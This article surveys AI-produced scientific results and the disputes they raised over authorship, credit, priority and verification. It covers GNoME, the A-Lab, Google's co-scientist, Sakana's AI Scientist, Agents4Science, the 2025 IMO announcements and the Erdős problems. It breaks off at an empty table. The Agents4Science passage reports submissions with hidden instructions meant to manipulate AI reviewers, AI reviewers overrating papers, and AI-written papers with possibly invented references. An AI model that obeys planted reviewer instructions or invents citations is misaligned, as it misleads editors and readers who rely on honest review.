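# Announcing Scientific Results Produced by AI: Credit, Authorship and Coordination with Academic Researchers

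## Rules for credit and priority before AI labs announced results

AI companies now announce scientific results, mostly mathematical proofs, that their own models produced with little human help. Academics had worked on some of the problems for decades. The announcements have started arguments about whose name belongs on such a paper, what a company owes to the researchers whose ideas or problems it used, and whether it should warn those researchers and let outsiders check the work before it publishes. The arguments have been strongest in mathematics, and mathematicians wrote the first guidelines addressed to AI labs.

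People on every side of these arguments appeal to rules that predate the announcements. Journals defined authorship, learned societies had codes on credit, and mathematicians had customs they seldom needed to write down. Nearly all of these rules assumed that a person had done the work, perhaps with a machine's help.

### Who counts as an author

An author is a person or body that a paper names as responsible for it. The author receives the credit and answers for the errors. One widely used definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals outside its own membership also follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

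1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the paper, or revising it critically for its intellectual content;
3. final approval of the published version;
4. agreement to answer for the whole work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any doubt about its accuracy or integrity.

Someone who only raised the money, ran the research group or corrected the English goes into the acknowledgements. The committee also says that anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the others, so that a senior colleague cannot exclude a junior one by never showing them the draft. If the researchers cannot agree on who qualifies, their institution investigates, not the journal's editor.

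The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society whose journals and conferences publish much of theoretical computer science, has a shorter list of authorship criteria. ACM (2023) requires each author to be an identifiable human being, to have made substantial intellectual contributions to the work, and to take full responsibility for everything in it. ACM allows a pen name if it has accurate contact details for the person behind it, but does not allow anonymous or collective authorship. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, quoted the criteria in August 2026. By then, ACM had tightened the second criterion to require "substantial and demonstrable" contributions.

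ICMJE allows a group name on the author line if the paper identifies the members who take responsibility as authors, but ACM does not allow group names at all. This difference mattered little to most researchers until a mathematics paper listed a company as an author.

Neither definition records who did what. Many journals do this with the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles including conceptualization, methodology, software, validation and writing the original draft. The journal prints each person's roles with the paper. ACM recommends the same labels for describing people in the acknowledgements. Having a CRediT role doesn't entitle someone to authorship. Supervision and acquiring funds are both CRediT roles, for example, but neither is enough on its own under ICMJE's criteria. ICMJE encourages journals to publish contributor lists, but concedes that they don't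 settle how much someone must contribute to qualify as an author.

### The bar on AI authors

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By January 2023 at least four articles had credited it as a co-author, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023), and publishers reacted within weeks. Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, ruled that it would not accept any large language model (LLM, the type of system behind ChatGPT) as a credited author, in an editorial excerpted in NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023). The Science journals also banned AI-generated text and figures. Sankaran's *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (2023) quotes their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, as writing, "An AI programme cannot be an author." The preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers,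 also refused to list AI tools as authors. According to UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers, arXiv's reasons were that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to the server's terms.

The most influential text was the position statement of 13 February 2023 from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises journals on misconduct. COPE (2023) gave two reasons for barring AI tools from authorship: they cannot take responsibility for the work, and they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

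These reasons exclude different things. A program has no legal standing, but the company that runs it does, and can sign a licence and declare its financial interests. COPE's wording therefore leaves room for a corporate author, meaning a company named in place of individuals. The responsibility requirement is harder to meet, and publishers apply it to people too. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* denies authorship to human ghostwriters because a ghostwriter can make an article readable but cannot verify it.

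Since 2023 publishers have relaxed their rules on using AI but still don't accept AI systems as authors. In November 2023 the Science journals dropped their ban on AI-written text, on condition that authors disclose the tool and the full prompt, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported. In January 2026 ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. Under the current recommendations, authors should not list an AI system as an author or co-author, or cite one as an author. ACM had changed its disclosure rule by June 2026, when the blog post *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) discussed it. The new wording appears in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* from SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education. Authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing, but they must describe in detail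 any AI use that bears on the paper's conclusions.

COPE's reasoning is still the model for other policies. The American Mathematical Society adopted it for its journals and reproduces it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Purdy compared the policies of a range of journals and publishers in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* and found no exception to the bar on AI authorship. arXiv holds each named author responsible for a paper's entire contents, however they were produced. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, warned that clear evidence of unchecked LLM output could bring a one-year ban on submissions, Research Information reported.

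Together these rules can leave a paper with no eligible author. Suppose a model finds an entire proof after somebody types in a single prompt. The person made no substantial intellectual contribution, and the model cannot accept responsibility. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* forbids researchers to present AI-generated analyses or conclusions as human-derived, so the person cannot claim the proof as their own. Disclosing the model's role makes the paper honest, but the person still doesn't meet the first criterion. The rules worked well for the chatbots of 2023, which helped with drafting, but they fitted the proofs of 2026 badly, which led to the dispute over AI authorship that summer.

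### Credit and priority in mathematics

Mathematicians usually list the names on a joint paper in alphabetical order. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) explains that ideas grow out of long discussions among all the partners, so trying to say afterwards who contributed which one is often meaningless. Almost 60% of joint papers from 2009 to 2013 listed their authors alphabetically, though this somewhat overstates how many did so by choice, since two names fall into alphabetical order half the time by chance. Still, the field has no general notion of a "first author", and Bernstein's *Authorship policies* points out that the order gives no clue to who led the work. Credit for a mathematics paper is therefore close to all-or-nothing, unlike in the laboratory sciences, where it also depends on an author's place in the list.

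Priority is the credit for making a result public first. Mathematicians usually establish it by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and arXiv stamps each version with a date. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) calls this standard practice. Journals are too slow to establish who was first, and the same code defines excessive delay by an editor as more than a year with no word beyond the first acknowledgement.

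Anyone who is first to a result must still cite the earlier work that its ideas came from or first appeared in. Under the European code, authors should search carefully for earlier versions of their result and promptly correct any missing attribution. Presenting a theorem learned from a lecture or a conversation as one's own is plagiarism, even if nobody had published it. The ethical guidelines of the American Mathematical Society (2005), last revised in 2022, extend credit to unpublished material, websites and bare announcements, "because the knowledge that something is true or false is valuable". For example, a mathematician who hears that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it, and should credit whoever shared that information.

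For the same reason, a premature announcement does harm by discouraging competitors from working on a problem that may still be open. Both societies therefore expect anyone who announces a theorem to supply the full details soon afterwards.

The American guidelines also cover concurrent work, where separate groups reach the same or closely related results at about the same time. Researchers may not claim independence on the grounds that they did not know of widely circulated results. If independent researchers discover they have proved the same theorem, it "may be desirable" for one to offer the other joint authorship. This is only a suggestion, and neither code requires researchers to tell a competitor before posting a preprint. In small fields, people tended to know who was working on what and coordinated out of courtesy.

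The American Mathematical Society addresses its guidelines to individuals and to institutions that employ mathematicians, which include AI companies with mathematicians on staff. But the Society acknowledges in the preamble that it cannot enforce the guidelines, and a company has less to fear from the disapproval of colleagues than an assistant professor does.

### How a proof wins acceptance

Checking a proof can take years after it is posted. The authors present it in seminars, where specialists question particular steps, and referees later review the manuscript for a journal. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures at Cambridge in June 1993. Questions during refereeing exposed a gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help. Some authors have organised their own checking. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University recruited nearly a hundred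 volunteers to check the first proof of the alternating sign matrix conjecture, a counting problem about certain grids of numbers.

All of these rules depend on someone being able to answer questions about the work. The European Mathematical Society's code makes every named author jointly responsible for the paper and expects authors to take care that the mathematics is correct. It does not explicitly require them to understand their own proofs, but before AI there was hardly any way to meet those obligations without understanding the argument. Readers took it for granted that the people who signed a proof could explain it.

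A computer can check a formal proof. In Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, a mathematician can write both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that each step follows logically from the axioms or from something it has already checked. A missing step produces an error, or a warning if the writer has filled it with a placeholder. When the kernel accepts a proof that has no placeholders and no extra assumptions, the theorem as stated in the code follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The kernel cannot check that the code states the same theorem as the paper, so someone must confirm this. That gap caused trouble in the autumn of 2026. The kernel also cannot establish whether the theorem is new or important, or whose ideas the proof uses.

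### Groups and machines on the author line

Mathematicians have sometimes published collective work under invented names. In the 1930s a group of mostly French mathematicians began to write a series of textbooks under the name of Nicolas Bourbaki, a mathematician they had made up. They argued over drafts and signed none of the volumes individually. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on a problem in the comments of a blog. Participants in this first Polymath project found a new proof of a theorem called density Hales–Jewett and published it under the name D.H.J. Polymath. The comments remained online, so readers could see who had suggested what. ACM's present rules would not allow either name to be listed as an author.

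Zeilberger went furthest and has credited a computer as co-author for decades. Its name, "Shalosh B. Ekhad", is Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 that was Zeilberger's first machine. Journals have accepted this. The *Doron Zeilberger* entry in dblp, an index of computer science papers, lists a 2024 article with Ekhad in *Mathematics in Computer Science*, a Springer Nature journal, a year after the publisher barred LLMs from authorship. That may be simply because Ekhad is not an LLM. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because Zeilberger wrote or directed the programs, signed the papers too and could answer for them, and Ekhad never took the place of a person who could have signed.

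The largest groups are in experimental physics. ATLAS is one of the detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made the comparison in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), after OpenAI had signed a mathematics paper with only the company's name. The ATLAS paper, however, lists nearly three thousand individual names at the end. Fortnow thought that if OpenAI sent its paper to a journal, it should likewise list everyone who had worked on the model and appoint a corresponding author to handle the legal duties in COPE's statement. He would not list the mathematicians whose work had gone into the training data as authors, even if someone could identify them all, because researchers cite the people they rely on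 rather than adding them to the author line.

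## Announced discoveries in materials, biology and machine learning, 2023 to 2025

Disputes over AI discoveries began outside mathematics. From 2023, companies announced results in chemistry, biology and machine learning, and experts in those fields argued more about whether the results were discoveries than about authorship.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that the company considered promising candidates for synthesis. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called the discovery "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

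GNoME is a neural network that predicts how stable a crystal will be. DeepMind's researchers generated candidate structures, used GNoME to pick out the promising ones and checked those with density functional theory, a standard method for calculating a crystal's energy. They then added the results to GNoME's training data for the next round. A crystal counted as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. As evidence that these computer predictions would hold up in a laboratory, DeepMind pointed to 736 of the structures, which other research groups had made independently, and to the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California.

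The following spring, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the first 250 entries in GNoME's public archive and 10 more picked at random from the full database of 384,870. They matched all ten random picks to structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. Many entries looked new only because the calculation, which in effect assumes absolute zero, had put very similar elements, such as terbium and samarium, in separate fixed positions. At the temperatures chemists use to make these compounds, the two kinds of atom would almost certainly mix at random, giving a variant of something already known.

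Cheetham and Seshadri sampled only 260 entries, but across the whole database they also counted more than 18,000 compounds containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. They also objected to the word "materials", which in their field means compounds with some demonstrated function. By that standard, GNoME had proposed compounds but produced no new materials. The two chemists did find the overall compositions credible and the approach sound.

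The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made physical samples. Software chose a recipe for each target compound from the published literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The lab then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine learning models interpreted the pattern, and if the target made up less than half the powder, the system tried another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which had co-authors from Google DeepMind, came out in Nature on the same day as the GNoME paper and reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

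Doubts emerged within days, according to VentureBeat. In March 2024, chemists from Princeton and University College London published a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined the 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, in which two elements share the same positions at random. The A-Lab had targeted ordered versions of these compounds.

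One of the 43 was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordering of its atoms would have produced extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, but these were missing. The powder matched a mixed oxide that chemists had studied for many years. Five others were close relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements by digitising the published plots, and they did not claim their own interpretations were definitive. They mainly argued that nobody has a reason to infer a new compound from a pattern that known compounds can explain.

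In 2026, more than two years after the paper appeared, Nature published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They said that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. After reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and classed four as inconclusive. Independent reviewers checked the reanalysis. In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials", and the abstract now gives 36 compounds from 57 targets.

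The correction resolves only part of the dispute, because the two groups were counting different things. In their amended 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues count a partially disordered version of the target as a success. Leeman and colleagues objected that the disordered version was usually a known material. The groups also still disagree about some of the measurements. The critics judged that 18 of the patterns fit too poorly to prove anything, whereas the A-Lab team maintains that all 36 patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is included. The team has given up the novelty claim that made the paper famous, but the amended paper's one-line summary still mentions 41 novel compounds, and DeepMind's announcement still says the lab made "more than 41 new materials".

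Later experiments suggest that predictions of this kind often fail. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) describes attempts to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. Most did not form as predicted, and only four gave ordered structures that nobody had reported before. The group used a single method, melting the ingredients in an electric arc, so some of the compounds that failed to form might still be made another way. Success also depends heavily on the choice of targets. The paper cites a team that restricted itself to one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted.

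### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of language models that generate hypotheses, criticise one another's suggestions and rank them. Its best-known test used an unpublished finding by José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These elements build their own protein shell but lack the tail they need to enter a new cell. The puzzle was how the same elements turn up in many species of bacteria. The Imperial group's experiments had shown that the elements take tails from different kinds of phage, and each kind of tail gives access to different hosts.

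The group had held this result back because a patent was pending. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the co-scientist received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The system's main hypothesis was the one the group had confirmed, which Costa said had taken the researchers several years to reach. Horizons concluded that the system could have had no prior information about the study.

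The experiments were unpublished, but the co-scientist had a good deal to work from. The material it received included the group's 2023 paper, which reported that the elements steal phage tails. At that time the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that all the parts of the answer were already in print, in different papers, and that the system put them together. It may have succeeded partly because it was not limited by the assumption that had held the researchers back. Combining published findings in this way is useful, but it is a narrower ability than the headlines implied. The years that Costa mentioned also included laboratory work, which the co-scientist did not do.

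Credit caused little trouble here. The biologists had their experimental results before the system proposed anything, and they had agreed to the test. Google's paper about the system lists Penadés and Costa as authors alongside the company's researchers, and does not list the AI. PsyPost reports that studies using the co-scientist have since appeared in the journals Cell and Advanced Science. The arrangement worked because Google collaborated with the researchers whose problem it was. A company that put the same question to the system on its own and posted the answer could have made the hypothesis public while the group was still waiting for its patent.

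One correct hypothesis is little evidence of how often the system is right. Google Research also asked experts to rate the system's output on 11 research goals, and they preferred it to other models' output, though the company acknowledged that the sample was small. Nature published the co-scientist paper on 19 May 2026. On the same day, Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

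### Why a material or a drug target is harder to check than a proof

A specialist can find a mistake in a written proof using only the manuscript, and if the proof is in Lean, a computer can check the steps. The evidence for a new material is a powder in a laboratory, and the paper contains only measurements of it. Several structures can produce the same diffraction pattern, so a good fit does not show that the intended compound is present. The chemist must also rule out known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients, which may require a purer sample or a different instrument.

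Novelty is hard to establish too, because no catalogue is complete. Di Gianluca and colleagues meant to count only unreported compounds, and screened their targets mainly through the databases. They later searched more thoroughly and found papers reporting three of the compounds they had made, as well as a 1974 paper that listed the composition of a fourth without giving its structure.

A drug target takes longer still to confirm, because the claim is about what will happen in a living body. Nature published the co-scientist paper alongside one about Robin, another group's AI system, which had suggested a drug candidate not previously proposed for a particular eye disease. The researchers behind Robin noted that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026). Biologists raised a related complaint in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that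 its Claude agents had found an uncatalogued pattern in DNA. They replied that finding such patterns is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what the patterns do (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

Leeman and colleagues found the main problem with the A-Lab paper using published plots, the ICSD and their knowledge of crystal chemistry. They needed no new experiments, which matters because outside reviewers cannot repeat months of laboratory work in the days before an announcement. Review alone was no guarantee, since Nature's referees had already passed the paper. It would have helped to give crystallographers the raw diffraction data and ask them specifically whether known compounds could explain it.

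A company that can't yet confirm a result can at least say how far the work has got. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of laboratory automation, recommends that each study specify whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Under that rule, DeepMind would have described its 2.2 million crystals as predicted. A scientist quoted by Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine, would reserve the word "discovery" for something a researcher has conceived, made and validated.

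### The AI Scientist and consent to review

Experiments in machine learning are mostly programs, so a single AI system can carry out a whole project without a laboratory. Sakana AI, a company based in Tokyo, built one called the AI Scientist, which proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and drafts the paper. In early 2025 the company sent three of its papers, unedited, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in the field.

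One of the three AI-generated papers passed peer review. Reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which Sakana AI said put it ahead of 55% of the human-authored papers. R&D World (2025) reported that the reviewers knew some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. An editor's note added that another company, Autoscience, said it had done this first, having announced on 3 March that papers by its agent Carl had passed peer review.

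Sakana's result is weaker evidence of scientific ability than "passed peer review" suggests. According to The Decoder, people chose the research topic and selected the most promising papers to submit, so the system's real success rate was not one in three. Workshops also accept 60 to 70% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at main conferences. Sakana acknowledged that none of the three papers met its own standard for the main ICLR conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also acknowledged that the workshop had a lower bar when they published the full account in Nature that March.

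Sakana AI handled consent more carefully. Its *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* records that the conference leadership and workshop organisers cooperated fully, and that an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. The company had also decided beforehand to withdraw any paper the workshop accepted, and it withdrew the successful one before publication. The company's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated manuscripts belonged in the same venues as human ones.

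Critics say that companies that submit generated papers without asking are using volunteers to test a product. Reviewers give their time to help colleagues and to keep up with their field. A generated paper may have no author who will learn from the comments, and a company can use a favourable score as advertising. The reviewers of Sakana's papers were also unpaid, but they knew they might be given generated papers, and the organisers could have refused.

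### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference on 22 October 2025, avoided the problem of consent by openly inviting AI-generated papers. Journals and conferences did not allow AI authors, and researchers often hid how much they used AI, so the organisers had found the use of AI in research hard to study. Their rules required an AI system as first author, allowed humans as co-authors, and required authors to disclose how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. One academic called the idea "at best, an amusing curiosity" in Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025).

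The organisers of the Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed each of the remaining 253, and human experts then reviewed the 79 with an average score of at least 4 out of 6. The conference accepted 48. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) compares the models' scores with those of the human experts.

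| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers (1 to 6) | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's scores alone would have sent the average submission to the human reviewers. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable results. The AI reviewers did catch real errors, including a number in one paper's text that contradicted its table. Two submissions contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

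An automated search looked for every reference in the 253 submissions, and only 111 submissions (about 44%) had none flagged as possibly invented. Some authors reported that the models overstated their findings and rarely came up with original experiments.

Papers that were almost entirely AI-made at every stage accounted for 23.3% of submissions to Agents4Science but 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that human involvement improved the work. The difference may be due to chance, since only 48 papers were accepted and authors estimated their own share of the work. The conference also excluded papers that relied substantially on laboratory experiments by humans, so its results provide little evidence about fields like chemistry. The organisers recommended that journals adopt a similar disclosure checklist to record what AI did at each stage of a project, much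 as CRediT records people's roles.

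## The Olympiad and Erdős problem announcements of 2025

Mathematicians had their first public disputes with AI companies in 2025, neither of which involved an important new theorem. In July, after the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people argued mainly about when the companies should have announced their results. In October, people argued mainly about whether an AI model had solved anything new on a website of old problems posed by Paul Erdős.

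### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each. AFP (2025) reported that 641 students from 112 countries competed in July 2025, and that AI companies privately tested their models on the same problems.

At about 1 a.m. in California on Saturday 19 July, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level, with full marks on five of the Olympiad's six problems. Google DeepMind announced the same score, 35 out of 42, on Monday 21 July in Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

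The companies gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked of them. Harmonic, a start-up, wrote on 20 July that the IMO Board wanted it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, DeepMind had prepared its announcement for that date and brought it forward after OpenAI's post. Willison (2025) collected statements from both companies. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. He mentioned no date, and said DeepMind now had permission to publish. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a Board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay.

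All of this can be true because only Google had officially entered, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported. According to Brown, the IMO had emailed OpenAI two months earlier about a version of the contest in Lean, and the company declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. The Board apparently gave the longer timetable to the companies it was dealing with, while OpenAI heard a shorter one from a single board member before it posted. Sources disagree on whether OpenAI kept even to the shorter one. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts the post just after the closing ceremony, as Brown does, but *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* repeats a second-hand claim that it came before the ceremony.

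The organisers could not have enforced either timetable. One of the coordinators, who mark the contest, wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that no formal agreements or regulations governed the companies' participation. A company outside the official process could therefore publish first without breaking any promise. DeepMind cooperated, but a competitor with the same score got the first headlines.

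The delay was for the students' benefit. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader complained that the press had written about AI instead of the students. Another coordinator reported a general feeling among IMO officials that OpenAI's conduct was "rude and inappropriate". OpenAI may well have honoured the request it received, but it could easily have asked what the other companies had agreed to. It would have lost only publicity by waiting another week, since nobody earns priority by solving an exam problem. A researcher who holds back a new theorem for a week might lose the credit for it, so this courtesy is harder to ask for in research.

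### Who marked the solutions

OpenAI itself chose the three former IMO medallists who graded its proofs. They graded each proof independently, and then all three had to agree on the score. The company also published the proofs, so any competent reader could check the marking. When Jiang (2025) opened a Lean community discussion with a link to Wei's post, another member linked to the proofs within the hour.

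IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they used for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in the company's announcement. But according to a note at the end of that announcement, the IMO checked only the answers, not the system or process that produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that Dolinar told the press the IMO could not validate how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

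How a model was prepared and run affects what its gold medal means. DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on approaching IMO questions. Models also often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, as Scientific American noted. This is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper.

Some graders objected to the phrase "officially graded" altogether. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for an opinion is not official marking. The coordinator quoted earlier recalled company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for scripts to be marked on the spot. Students' marks are based on confidential marking schemes, and coordinators discuss the marks with one another and with team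 leaders. The objection is weaker in DeepMind's case, since Dolinar had confirmed its score by name.

DeepMind had made a similar announcement in July 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 28 points and reaching a silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so other researchers could verify them without relying on markers chosen by the company. DeepMind published a full account of AlphaProof's methods in Nature only in November 2025, nearly 16 months after the announcement and about four months after Gemini had reached gold by a different approach. Until then, other researchers could not properly study how the system had found its proofs.

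### GPT-5 and the ten "unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions scattered through papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website called Erdős Problems. Bloom marked a problem "open" if he knew of no paper that solved it. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that, in practice, at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution and failed to find one. An "open" problem might therefore have been solved decades ago. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before finding a solution in a 1976 paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", was too general to help anyone searching for it.

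In October 2025 Sawhney tried GPT-5 Pro on Problem 339. The question comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many to read through. Given a screenshot of Bloom's page, the model found a published solution on the first attempt. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had "solved" (his quotation marks) the problem by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that Sawhney had by then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. The two ran similar searches on every problem that Bloom listed as open. Each prompt contained a link or screenshot and told GPT-5 to look online for a solution, regardless of how the problem was labelled.

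Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten solutions to problems "listed as open", along with significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then made a much larger claim, that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reproduces the posts. "Found solutions" could mean either finding a paper that already contained a proof or devising a new one, but "previously unsolved" was wrong.

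On 17 October, Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared. According to Marcus, Bubeck deleted his own post about "found" solutions the next day and said that readers had misunderstood it. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake. Bubeck's first post shows that people at OpenAI had known from the start what the model had done. A message to Bloom before Weil posted would probably have prevented the affair.

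Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, published their paper on 20 November. They accurately reported that, for the ten problems, GPT-5 had found solutions others had already published. The searches were impressive in their own right. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper and relied mainly on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For Problem 515, the model found a paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the question. An ordinary keyword search would have been unlikely to find it.

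The same paper also warns about unattributed proofs. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of checks needed by a kind of error-correcting code that must avoid certain patterns in a network of *n* points. After several faulty attempts, GPT-5 proved that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, and the two researchers then found a construction that needs no more than that. They were excited to have an exact answer, but soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same one nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to Alon's. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the reference to Alon's work.

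Mathematicians were already expected to search for earlier versions of a result before claiming it. The ten Erdős problems show how hard that search can be, even for experts. The codes example adds a new difficulty, because a proof written by a model may come from a paper in the model's training data that the user has never seen. Anyone who gets a proof from a model therefore has to search separately for its source. In August 2026, mathematicians complained that OpenAI had not done this well enough.

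### Classifying the later results

After the GPT-5 episode, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting on the Erdős Problems site about literature searches that had found no solution. Bubeck and colleagues call these searches a "soft certificate" that a problem is open, which is useful but not conclusive. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333 and said it was probably the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. It was the second time Barreto had made this mistake, and he asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

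Less than two weeks later, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", but noted that similar results by similar methods had already been published.

Tao started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each problem. It separates new proofs from literature searches and partial progress, so that finding an old paper no longer counts as solving a problem. A team led by Google DeepMind developed more detailed categories for its own results. In December 2025 the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 13 useful answers as follows.

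| Category | What the AI did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
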